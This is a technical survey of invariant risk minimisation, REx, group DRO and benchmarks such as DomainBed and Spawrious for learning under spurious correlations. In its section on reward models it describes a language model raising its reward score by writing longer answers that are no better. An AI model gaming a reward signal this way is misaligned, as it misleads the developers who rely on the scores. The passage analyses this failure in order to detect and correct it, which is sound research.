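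Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharp threshold in the number of training environments IRM needs for classification. In their model, the invariant features have the same normal distribution given the label in every environment, while the means of $d_e$ other features vary between environments. The input is an invertible mixture of all these features, and each environment supplies infinite data. If the mixture is linear and there are more than $d_e$ environments, IRM finds the best predictor based on the invariant features. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training risk than the invariant one.

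For example, suppose two spurious features have average strengths of 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 1 in another, with equal noise, and both point to the right label. Each feature's average strength changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 in both, so IRM's invariance constraint does not rule it out. When both features reverse, the sum does too. In general, a combination of $d_e$ spurious features looks stable across $E$ environments if it satisfies $E-1$ linear equations, and with equal noise such a combination always exists when $E\le d_e$.

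For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can behave like the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and like the ERM predictor far from it. This difference hardly affects the IRM penalty, which depends only on the training environments. If the spurious correlations reverse in a test environment that is distant enough, this predictor's accuracy is almost zero. The same holds for REx and similar penalties. The theorem proves that such predictors exist, but not that gradient descent will find one, and training on Colored MNIST evidently did not produce one.

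Ahuja and colleagues defend IRM by comparing how much data each method needs. In cases where ERM would stay biased even with infinite data, such as when colour depends on the label, IRM comes close to the desired predictor with a finite sample if the training environments are informative enough. Calling this predictor the desired one assumes that, in at least one of the environments to guard against, the invariant features contain all the information the input has about the label. On Colored MNIST, this is the environment with an agreement rate of 0.5. The two papers are compatible because IRM can beat ERM, but only when the environments vary in enough ways to expose the spurious features.

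### What the gradient penalty misses

The penalty is also weaker than the constraint it replaces, because some predictors with zero penalty are not invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge. Kamath and colleagues showed that this can make the practical form of IRM perform worse than ERM in the two-bit problem, when shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and the training agreement rates are 0.8 and 0.75.

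With squared loss and labels of $\pm1$, the penalty for a predictor $f$ is zero if $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fy]$ in each environment. Let $f$ have size $a$ when the cues agree and $b$ when they disagree, with its sign given by shape. For a shape reliability of $s$, solving the two equations gives the shape predictor, $a=b=2s-1$, and the useless $a=b=0$. It also gives a third kind of solution:

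$$a+b=\frac{1}{2s-1},\qquad a^2+b^2=1.$$

At $s=0.9$ one such predictor has $a\approx0.956$ and $b\approx0.294$, so its confidence depends heavily on colour. Here are the losses, as half the squared error:

| Predictor | $q=0.8$ | $q=0.75$ | Reversal, $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Zero penalty, not invariant | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

The second predictor has a lower training loss and no penalty, so it scores better on the practical objective however large $\lambda$ is. Under reversal, its loss is higher than that of ERM. It still predicts the label indicated by shape, so its accuracy stays at 90% and the higher loss comes from its confidence. The equations have such a solution only when $s$ is at least about 0.854. In Colored MNIST $s$ is 0.75, so this problem does not arise there in the squared-loss calculation, and success on Colored MNIST is not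 evidence that the penalty works when the invariant feature is more reliable.

### Environments that differ in noise

REx has a different blind spot, which comes from treating every difference in risk as a sign of a spurious feature. This is why unbounded extrapolation led to a rule that copies $x_2$ in the regression example. To see which kind of noise is to blame, let the cause, the label noise and the noise in the spurious feature have separate variances $A$, $B$ and $C$. The rule $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has an expected squared error of

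$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2A+(1-w_2)^2B+w_2^2C.$$

If only $C$ differs between environments, the risks are equal only when $w_2=0$, and the causal rule has the lowest risk under that constraint. If only $B$ differs, the risks are equal only when $w_2=1$. Risk is then lowest at $w_1=0$, where the rule copies the spurious feature. IRM avoids this error because noisier labels raise the risk of the causal rule without changing its best weight.

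In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, REx and IRM recovered the weights about equally well when the noise in the spurious features varied between environments. When the label noise varied instead, the squared error in the weights on non-causal inputs reached 19.2 for REx in one set-up, against 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of the labels from each environment's risk did not solve the problem and made REx worse in cases it had handled well. Before using REx, it is therefore worth checking whether some environments have less reliable labels or poorer measurements than others.

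### Shifts that no environment contains

Even a perfect algorithm can learn only from the variation in its training data. Suppose that every Colored MNIST image also has a border that agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments and, given the label, is independent of shape and colour. IRM and REx can reject colour, but in training the border is as invariant as shape and predicts the label more accurately. The most accurate rule based on border and shape therefore uses the border alone, and it is right 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time if the border's correlation with the label reverses.

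The training data would be the same whether the border stays reliable permanently or reverses tomorrow, so more data from these environments would not settle the matter. Statisticians call the worst-case risk here partially identified, because the data determine how it depends on changes in colour but not how far the border can change.

An engineer can still limit the worst-case loss by assuming a lower bound on the border's agreement rate. If the bound is 0.6, the minimax predictor is the one fitted at 0.6. Its worst-case log loss is 0.547, only slightly better than the 0.562 from shape alone. If the agreement rate stays at 0.9, its loss is 0.456, compared with 0.277 for the predictor fitted at 0.9. The engineer has to choose the bound from knowledge of how borders arise, because the data don't support one value over another.

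Paired examples can supply the missing direction. A pair consists of two inputs that differ in the suspect feature and should receive the same prediction, such as the same digit with two different borders. Training adds a penalty on the difference between the outputs:

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2.$$

For a linear model, the outputs on a pair differ by $w\cdot(x-x')$, so under a strong penalty each pair removes one direction from the model. If the spurious features span $d_e$ directions, $d_e$ independent pairs are enough to remove them all. IRM needs more than $d_e$ environments in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Pairs work even when the border agrees with the label in every training example. In that case JTT has no conflicting examples to find, and IRM has no variation between environments to use.

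To make the pairs, someone must already suspect that the border is spurious and be able to change it without changing the digit. If the edit also blurred the digit, the model would learn to ignore useful detail. A network needs more pairs than a linear model, because equal outputs on a few edited images do not guarantee equal outputs on images unlike them.

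## Testing whether a model holds up across environments

Held-out data from the training environments do not show how a model will perform after a reversal. An engineer who knows the spurious feature can calculate that performance from the model's accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples. If the engineer does not know the feature, a test can mislead even when it includes a reversed environment, because a model that fails there may score best on the data used to choose between models.

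### Drawing the accuracy line

Suppose a model's accuracy is $a$ on aligned examples and $c$ on conflicting ones. If only the proportions of the groups change and the classes stay balanced, its accuracy at agreement rate $q$ is

$$A(q)=qa+(1-q)c.$$

The test has five steps:

1. Collect new examples that played no part in training or tuning, and record the label and the spurious feature of each.
2. Measure accuracy in every group.
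3. Average the aligned groups to get $a$ and the conflicting groups to get $c$.
4. Plot $A(q)$ from $q=0$ to $q=1$. The slope is $a-c$, so a flat line means that a reversal would not change accuracy.
5. Test the model in a real environment with a known agreement rate, and check that the result falls on the line.

Conflicting examples should make up a large share of the sample. Among 1,000 random examples from an environment with $q=0.85$, only about 150 conflict, so if $c$ is near 55%, its standard error is about 4 points. With 500 conflicting and 500 non-conflicting examples, the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

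In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments on news articles. The spurious feature was whether a comment concerned a particular demographic group. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half concerned the group. Toxicity and the spurious feature agreed at rates of 0.8 and 0.9 in the two training environments and 0.1 at test time, as in Colored MNIST.

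For comments about Black people, the ERM classifier scored 85.3% on held-out comments from the training environments, where the pooled rate was 0.85, and 48.2% after the reversal. These two results determine the line:

$$0.85a+0.15c=85.3,\qquad 0.10a+0.90c=48.2.$$

The solution is $a\approx92.7$ and $c\approx43.3$. The same calculation for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which scored 80.6% and 58.1%, gives 85.1 and 55.1. The two lines cross at an agreement rate of about 0.61, so ERM is the better choice above that rate and IRM below it. The results for all four demographic groups are:

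| Comments about | ERM, aligned | ERM, conflicting | IRM, aligned | IRM, conflicting | IRM is ahead when $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 92.7% | 43.3% | 85.1% | 55.1% | 0.61 |
| Muslims | 91.9% | 43.8% | 85.9% | 53.8% | 0.63 |
| LGBTQ people | 90.1% | 51.9% | 82.3% | 58.1% | 0.44 |
| Neurodiverse people | 87.0% | 60.3% | 83.9% | 60.1% | Never |

A fairness measure in the same paper, the equalised odds distance, provides an independent check on the calculated slopes. It takes the difference in error rate between comments that concern the group and comments that do not, once for toxic comments and once for harmless ones, and averages the two. When aligned comments are easier for both labels, this distance equals $a-c$. For comments about Black people in the reversed data, the distance was 49.6 points for ERM and 29.8 for IRM, and the calculated slopes are 49.5 and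 30.0. The distance and the slope differ by at most 1.3 points across all eight classifiers.

The line fits well because Adragna and colleagues drew every environment from the same pool of comments, so only the group proportions changed. Under that condition, worst-group accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy for every mixture of the groups, including those with unbalanced classes. Accuracy can, however, fall below the conflicting average $c$. If the two conflicting groups have accuracies of 40% and 90%, $c$ is 65%, but accuracy is close to 40% in a test environment made up mostly of the first group.

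Even worst-group accuracy doesn't limit how far accuracy can fall if the examples within a group change, for example if all the blond men in CelebA's test set wore glasses, or if an unmeasured group appears. A point well below the line in step 5 suggests such a change.

### What the toxicity classifiers used

After the correlation was completely reversed, a classifier that used only the demographic group would have scored about 10%. Adragna and colleagues estimated that one unaffected by the correlation could reach 80%. ERM scored much higher than 10%, probably because comments about the group were hard to identify from the text. The classifiers were linear rules applied to a numerical summary of each comment.

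To test this explanation, the researchers gave both classifiers the missing fact as an extra input. Accuracy after the reversal then fell by an average of 12 points for ERM and 3 points for IRM. IRM had therefore learned to rely less on the demographic group than ERM did, but it still used it to some extent.

A second experiment suggested that IRM was relying on comment length. Summing the numerical codes of the words in a comment preserves information about its length, and averaging them largely removes it. With summed codes, ERM scored 56.5% after the reversal and IRM scored 62.3%. With averaged codes, ERM scored 12.0% and IRM scored 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. IRM can default to a constant prediction when the input has no invariant feature it can use. But averaging also makes the codes much smaller relative to the extra input that marks the demographic group, so length may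 not explain the whole difference.

If IRM relied on comment length, its success might not carry over to a site that limits length. Length stayed predictive across the three environments because all the comments came from one source.

IRM's advantage also depends on how the researchers chose its settings. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations, removed those that overfitted, and picked the one with the highest combined accuracy on familiar and reversed comments. That last step requires reversed comments, so an engineer who has never seen the reversal cannot do it.

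### How the validation set decides the result

DomainBed shows how much this choice matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built it to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets under equal conditions. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others with 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times. This took 45,900 networks. They chose among the settings in three ways:

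- Training-environment validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation withholds each training environment in turn and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the withheld environments.
- Test-environment validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

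With training-environment validation, ERM averaged 52.0% on Colored MNIST and IRM 51.8%. The developers of V-REx later reported 52.1%. It would be easy to conclude that the three methods handle the reversal equally well. The results for each held-out environment show otherwise:

| Held-out environment | Pooled agreement rate in training | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q=0.9$ | 0.45 | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
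| $q=0.8$ | 0.50 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| $q=0.1$ | 0.85 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Average | | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |

In the first two rows, the training data already contain the reversed environment. If the environments are the same size, colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so even ERM relies on shape. Only the third row tests an unseen reversal, and there all three methods score the same as a colour rule would. The most accurate rule on the pooled data would average $(75+75+10)/3\approx53.3\%$ across the three rows, and a shape rule would average 75%. V-REx's average implies a similar failure on the reversed environment, unless it did much worse than ERM in the other two.

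The validation rule makes this failure almost certain. When the reversed environment is held out, a colour rule scores 85% on validation data and a shape rule 75%, so the engineer will discard any model that has learned to ignore colour. Leave-one-out validation has the same flaw, since a colour rule scores 80% and 90% in the two withheld environments. The next table gives accuracy in the reversed environment under each rule:

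| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Leave-one-out validation | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Test-environment validation | 30.0% | 65.2% | 37.4% |

The random search had found IRM settings that withstand the reversal fairly well, but only test-environment validation selected them. The same rule raised ERM to just 30.0%, still worse than guessing. Group DRO also did poorly because DomainBed treats each environment as a group, which does not separate aligned images from conflicting ones. (The 65.2% is not directly comparable with IRM's 66.9% in the original experiment, because DomainBed uses different settings, as *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes.)

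Leave-one-out validation can even lower accuracy when the reversal is in the training data. ERM scored 46.0% and 46.6% in the environments with rates of 0.9 and 0.8, compared with about 73% under training-environment validation. With two training environments, leave-one-out validation trains each candidate on one and tests it on the other. A network that follows colour then scores between 10% and 20%, while one that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the method probably selected settings under which the networks learned very little.

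A better rule for this problem is to measure $a$ and $c$ on validation images with colour labels, then choose the model with the highest $A(0.5)$ or the highest worst-group accuracy. This doesn't require a reversed environment. At $q=0.5$ the colour rule scores 50% and the shape rule 75%, so the engineer keeps the shape rule. The engineer must know that colour is the feature to distrust, as group DRO also requires.

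### What parity with ERM shows

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that, under any one selection rule, no method beat ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets by more than one percentage point. Their ERM networks also outperformed earlier published methods. On PACS, whose environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, ERM averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. They suspect that larger networks, careful tuning and randomly altered training images explain ERM's strength, but they leave open whether other methods could do better with the same advantages.

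In six of the datasets, the environments differ in features such as drawing style, camera location or the angle of a digit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think these differences probably don't change the relation between image and label. If so, the parity between ERM and robust training is a good reason to start with ERM when one expects changes of this kind. Robust training can even lower accuracy on such datasets. On DomainNet, the largest dataset, ERM scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and group DRO 33.7%.

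These averages are little help in judging how methods handle reversals, which occur only in Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude from their results that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings. Any rule for choosing them depends on an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments, and the training data cannot confirm that assumption.

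### When higher accuracy on familiar data means lower accuracy after a shift

Several large comparisons suggest that a model's accuracy on familiar data usually rises and falls with its accuracy after the shift. If it always did, choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data would be harmless. Teney, Lin and colleagues review these comparisons in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Miller and colleagues, for example, found that the two accuracies almost always follow a straight line when plotted on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%.

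Colored MNIST shows how both patterns can arise. Consider models that recognise every digit but differ in how they resolve disagreements between colour and shape. If a model follows colour in a share $t$ of these cases and shape in the rest, its accuracy at agreement rate $q$ is

$$0.75+t\,(q-0.75).$$

Accuracy is $0.75+0.10t$ in training, where $q=0.85$, and $0.75-0.65t$ after the reversal, where $q=0.1$. Each point of accuracy gained on familiar data by relying on colour therefore lowers accuracy after the reversal by 6.5 points. If $q$ falls only to 0.8, both accuracies rise with $t$, so the correlation between them is positive. It becomes negative only when $q$ at test time drops below 0.75, the reliability of shape.

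If models all use shape alone but differ in how well they recognise digits, better recognition raises accuracy by the same amount in every environment. Accuracy in one environment will therefore correlate positively with accuracy in another when the models compared vary mainly in general skill, even when a reversal is possible. The correlation will be negative if the models vary in their reliance on colour.

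Teney and colleagues found the negative pattern in real data. Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, with test images from a hospital not in the training data. They took ten networks trained the same way from different random starts and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds for one to ten passes, which gave 1,000 ERM models. They also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed classifiers trained together to rely on different features.

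For nearly every starting network, more training passes raised accuracy on familiar images and lowered it on images from the new hospital. The varied classifiers made this trend much clearer. In some cases both accuracies rose at first, then accuracy on the new hospital's images fell while accuracy on familiar images kept rising. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where they used worst-group accuracy as the second measure, and a set of paper abstracts with test abstracts from a different period.

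A trade-off between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ERM models trained for ten passes, and pooled all ten starting networks, the points formed a vertical line because accuracy on familiar images was nearly constant while accuracy on new ones varied widely. Differences between the starting networks had hidden the trend within each of them. Keeping only the models with the best familiar accuracy has a similar effect, because it removes the models that could have shown a trade-off. A study that selects models this way can't find a trade-off even if one exists.

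Teney and colleagues do not estimate how often inverse patterns occur, and they had reason to look for them in datasets known for large shifts. Their results are a reason to save several checkpoints from each run and plot both accuracies over time. They cite *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), which covered a wider range of settings than earlier comparisons and found more varied patterns.

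### Spawrious: dogs on exchanged backgrounds

Colored MNIST is a toy problem, and the Waterbirds test set balances the backgrounds instead of reversing them. To create a more realistic reversal, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to generate 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings for *Spawrious*. They used a second model to caption the pictures and discarded those whose captions did not mention a dog.

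The benchmark has two kinds of task, each in three versions of increasing difficulty. In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own background in 97% of the pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures all share another background, whatever the breed. At test time, each breed appears on a background that was paired with a different breed in training. In one version, for example, the training bulldogs are mostly in the desert, but the test bulldogs are on dirt, the labradors' training background.

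In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds appear on one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds on another pair. The two groups of breeds swap backgrounds at test time. A model that used only the background would therefore score zero on both kinds of task, while random guessing would score 25%.

The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-50 on the easy and hard versions, and the average over all six versions for ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE penalise differences in the distribution of features between environments.

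| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, hard | Average, ResNet-50 | Average, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 58.7% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 80.6% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% | 63.5% |
| IRM | 75.5% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 60.9% | 71.9% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| CausIRL | 89.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
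| MMD-AAE | 78.8% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 54.4% | 70.2% | 71.9% |

All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new pictures from the training environments, so their accuracy there did not predict these losses. The models tended to confuse breeds in line with the backgrounds they had seen in training. On the hard one-to-one task, for instance, ERM's most common mistake was to label dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds were in snow, as most of the training labradors had been.

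Group DRO's small gain over ERM is not surprising, because its groups were the environments, as in DomainBed. Grouping by breed and background would not have solved the problem, because combinations such as bulldogs on dirt never occur in training and so cannot receive any weight. In the one-to-one tasks, such groups would at least have allowed training to give more weight to pictures with the shared background, where only the dog identifies the breed, but the many-to-many tasks have no such pictures.

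On Spawrious, CORAL beat ERM by more than seven points with both networks, even though Lynch and colleagues chose settings by accuracy in the training environments. On Colored MNIST, with settings chosen by the same kind of rule, CORAL scored only 10.1% after the reversal. The difference probably comes from how the labels are set. The dog determines the label in Spawrious, so a model can ignore the background without losing validation accuracy. But ignoring colour in Colored MNIST lowers validation accuracy by ten points, so a model that ignores it would not be selected.

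The ranking of methods changes with the network. MMD-AAE was the best method with ResNet-18 but did no better than ERM with ResNet-50. Lynch and colleagues also tuned settings on only two of the six versions and reused them on the others. Teney and colleagues criticise an earlier claim from this benchmark that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data are uncorrelated. Their objection is that every model in the comparison had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data.

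### Testing with few conflicting examples

Many benchmarks provide validation sets with plenty of conflicting examples, which few real projects have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods under harsher conditions, chosen to resemble applications such as medical diagnosis. Training and validation data were scarce, and the spurious correlation was extremely strong in both.

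They compared five ways of correcting a biased image classifier. Group DRO and last-layer retraining were the established methods, and the other three came from research on explaining a model's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that represents the spurious feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises the model during training if its output is sensitive to that direction.
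- Counterfactual knowledge distillation makes small changes to training images that would alter the model's decision, and adds the changed images to the training set. This counteracts the spurious correlation in the data.

Each dataset had one version in which the spurious feature was distributed symmetrically across the classes and one in which it was not. All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation require group labels, so Delzer and Bender tested those methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool, Spectral Relevance Analysis. It works by clustering maps that show which parts of each image influenced the model's decision.

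Explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation improved generalisation most consistently. The automated tool had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, so labels assumed in a benchmark may be hard to get in practice. Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender applied it to an already biased model instead of using it from the start.

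Delzer and Bender found that the choice of model and settings is unreliable when the validation set contains very few conflicting examples. This applies to every method. As with the smallest labelled subsets of Waterbirds, one image can change the measured accuracy by many points, so an engineer who compares 20 settings will probably choose one that scored well by chance. Delzer and Bender also note that results on earlier benchmarks were mixed, with ERM sometimes doing as well as the specialised methods. This noise could produce such results even if the methods differed in performance.

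### Language models and reward models

The accuracy line also applies to models that produce text or choose actions, if someone can score their output as right or wrong. For the agent in *Spurious Tool Use*, the aligned cases pair the formatting tags with a factual question, and the conflicting cases pair them with a mathematical one. Measuring how often the agent chooses the right tool in each kind of case would give $a$ and $c$ for a conversation log with any agreement rate.

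Reward models need a slightly different definition of agreement. A reward model assigns a score to an answer, and developers use such scores to train language models. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If the suspected spurious feature is length, a pair is aligned when the person preferred the longer answer and conflicting when the person preferred the shorter one. The usual loss for a pair is

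$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the request, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other one. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability.

Suppose that the longer answer is preferred in 85% of the training pairs, that the answer with better content is preferred in 75%, and that the two cues are independent given the preference. Colour and shape have these same reliabilities in Colored MNIST. The score that minimises the loss gives the longer answer an advantage of $\ln5.67\approx1.73$ and the answer with better content an advantage of $\ln3\approx1.10$. The model therefore picks the longer answer even when its content is worse. It is right on 85% of new pairs from the same source, but on none of the pairs where the shorter answer is preferred.

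Training a language model against these scores can change the agreement rate. The model can raise its score by 1.73 by writing a longer answer with the same content, so its answers may become longer without becoming better. Length then predicts quality less well than it did in the original pairs, and the reward model's accuracy declines along its line. Developers should therefore repeat the test on answers from the trained model.

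Group-robust preference training replaces the average loss over pairs with the highest average loss in any group:

$$\min_r\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

When the two groups are the aligned and conflicting pairs, the solution in this example ignores length for the same reason that group DRO ignores colour. Developers may instead group the pairs by who gave the preferences, for example by country. This protects a minority whose preferences differ from the majority's, but the model still relies on length if people in every country prefer the longer answer 85% of the time.

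### Whether scaling removes the error

As shown earlier, when colour predicts noisy labels better than shape does, ERM follows colour however much data it receives from the same environments. This is a reason to doubt that larger networks and more data will solve this problem, even though they have improved accuracy on many tasks.

Adding new environments helps only partly. Suppose half the images come from an environment with a rate of 0.9 and half from one with a rate of 0.1. Colour is then uninformative in the pooled data, and the best predictor that isn't given the environment uses shape, with a log loss of 0.562. A predictor given the environment could use colour in the right direction each time and reach 0.277. If the environments have unequal shares, ERM's predictor is a compromise that depends on those shares and may suit neither environment.

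The second part of the argument concerns models that act. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. A model that has only observed barometers can predict well and still choose useless actions, because its own interventions break the correlation it learned.

One reply is that large models can often infer which environment they are in. A web page contains clues about its source, date and likely readers, and a model can learn a different relation for each context. This answers the first part of the argument when the clues are present in both training and use, but it does not help if the correlation reverses in a context that looks just like the familiar one.

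Another reply is that text contains a lot of knowledge about causes. People learn most of their science from reading, not from experiments, and a language model may be able to do the same. A model may also find it hard to maintain many shallow rules that conflict with one another, so a correct account of the causes may fit a large and varied dataset better. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but a model can describe a cause correctly in one context and still rely on a shortcut in another. The second hypothesis also requires data in which the shortcut fails.

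A third reply is that a little further training can correct a pretrained model. The success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds supports this. But that retraining needed examples in which the background pointed to the wrong label, and retraining largely failed in the test with digits and vehicles, where the spurious feature matched the label in every training image. Continual training on data from the new environment can help, but it may only teach the model the new correlation, and it comes too late if the first errors cause serious harm.

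The image experiments suggest that scale helps but is not enough. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on Spawrious by seven points, to 70.2%, and ConvNeXt did better than ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. These networks also differ in design or in how well their pretraining suits the task, so the gains may not come from size alone. Teney and colleagues doubt that more uncurated data would prevent inverse patterns, because new examples from a biased source have the same bias. They cite evidence that CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, is robust because of the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity.

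The disagreement is therefore largely about data. If a larger training set includes many cases in which the shortcut fails, or clues to when it will fail, scaling can reduce the error. If it only repeats the same correlation more often, ERM does not push the model to drop the shortcut. An engineer can test this by training models of several sizes on the same data, then on larger and more varied sets, and comparing the slopes of their accuracy lines. Average accuracy could rise because of aligned examples alone, but a smaller slope together with a higher $c$ would show that the model depends less on the spurious feature.

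## Weighing average accuracy against stability

A model whose accuracy varies less with the agreement rate usually scores lower at the agreement rate of its training data. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. On Colored MNIST, a model that ignores colour loses 10 points. Some of this loss is needed to protect against a reversal of the correlation, but some comes from choices an engineer can change.

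### Where the cost comes from

| Source of the cost | Can better training reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Discarding a feature that carries information | Only if other features can supply the same information |
| Letting the noisiest environment dominate | Yes, by comparing each loss with the lowest one attainable there |
| Guarding against implausible conditions | Yes, by leaving them out of the uncertainty set |
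| Fitting small groups with little data | Partly, with more examples, stronger regularisation or less waste of data |

On Colored MNIST, discarding colour unavoidably lowers accuracy where the correlation holds, because only colour carries information about the flipped labels. Where the invariant features are merely hard to learn, learning them better can make up for the loss. In the error formula of Park and colleagues, removing a spurious product of 1 lowers the error in the conflicting groups but raises it in the aligned groups from 2.3% to 6.7%. If a better network also raises the core product from 3 to 4, the error is 2.3% in both kinds of group, so the aligned groups are no worse off than before. Training can also overcorrect by pushing the spurious product below zero, which gives the aligned groups the highest error.

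A Gaussian example in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* shows how the unavoidable loss in accuracy grows as the spurious feature gets stronger. The core and spurious features are normal with variance 1 and means of $\pm\mu_c$ and $\pm\mu_s$. One specialist classifier handles the aligned groups, and another handles the conflicting groups by using the spurious feature in the opposite direction. With $\mu_c=\mu_s=1$, each specialist is 92.1% accurate on its own groups, while a classifier that uses only the core feature is 84.1% accurate. Raising $\mu_s$ to 2 increases the specialists' accuracy to 98.7%. If aligned and conflicting examples are equally common, no single classifier without the group label can average more than 84.1% at either value of $\mu_s$.

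Wide uncertainty sets also slow down learning. Duchi and Namkoong study divergence balls whose function $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$, where a smaller $k$ admits larger shifts. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the lowest attainable one shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(2,\,k_*)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Halving the gap takes four times as much data for $k=2$, eight times as much for $k=1.5$ and 64 times as much for $k=1.2$. There is also a proof that no other estimator has a better rate in general, so an engineer can reduce the gap only by choosing a smaller set or collecting more data.

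Small groups are also easy to overfit. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected classifiers often fitted minority groups perfectly in training but still did poorly on new examples from them. Subsampling balances the groups by discarding data, which can lower average accuracy. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) compared it with reweighting on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was about the same, at 86.5% with subsampling and 86.1% with reweighting, but average accuracy was 87.3% with subsampling and 95.1% with reweighting.

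Whether robust training appears to lower average accuracy depends on which average a paper reports. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), Learning from Failure raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from ERM's 64.9% to 79.1% and average accuracy from 90.7% to 91.9%. ERM's usual average on this dataset is about 97%, so the 90.7% is probably an unweighted average over the balanced test set. Such an average, taken at an agreement rate of 0.5, already includes much of the benefit of robustness.

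### The break-even probability of a reversal

Ignoring colour on Colored MNIST lowers accuracy from 85% to 75% at the training rate and raises it from 10% to 75% under reversal. If a reversal has probability $p$, the shape rule has the higher expected accuracy when $p$ exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{\text{cost without a reversal}}{\text{cost without a reversal}+\text{gain under a reversal}}=\frac{10}{10+65}\approx13.3\%.$$

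Worst-case training increases log loss by 0.208 when the correlation holds and reduces it by 0.819 when the correlation reverses, so the two methods break even when the probability of reversal, $p$, is about 20%. The same figures apply if $p$ is the share of images from a reversed environment.

A reversal must be more likely to justify the accuracy that trained models lose on familiar data, because these models only partly protect against it. On Colored MNIST, the IRM network scored 16.6 points below ERM in training and 49.8 points above it under reversal, so the break-even probability of reversal is 25%. This estimate is slightly too high because ERM had memorised some training images. For the toxicity classifiers on comments about Black people, IRM scored 4.7 points below ERM on familiar comments and 9.9 points above it after the reversal, so the break-even probability is 32%.

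If the engineer knows $p$, neither ERM on the familiar data nor the shape predictor is the best choice. Average-risk training on a mixture with a share $p$ of reversed data minimises the expected loss directly. Reversed images are not essential for this, since an engineer with colour labels can reweight the training set. For $p=10\%$, conflicting images should count for 22.5% of the total instead of 15%. The table gives the expected log loss of each predictor:

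| Probability of reversal | Agreement rate in the mixture | ERM, familiar data | Shape alone | ERM, mixture | Cue the mixture predictor follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.354 | 0.562 | 0.354 | Colour |
| 10% | 0.775 | 0.457 | 0.562 | 0.441 | Colour |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.500 | Shape |
| 30% | 0.625 | 0.662 | 0.562 | 0.539 | Shape |
| 46.7% | 0.50 | 0.834 | 0.562 | 0.562 | Shape |

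At 20%, the mixture predictor has a loss of 0.404 if nothing changes and 0.887 if the correlation reverses.

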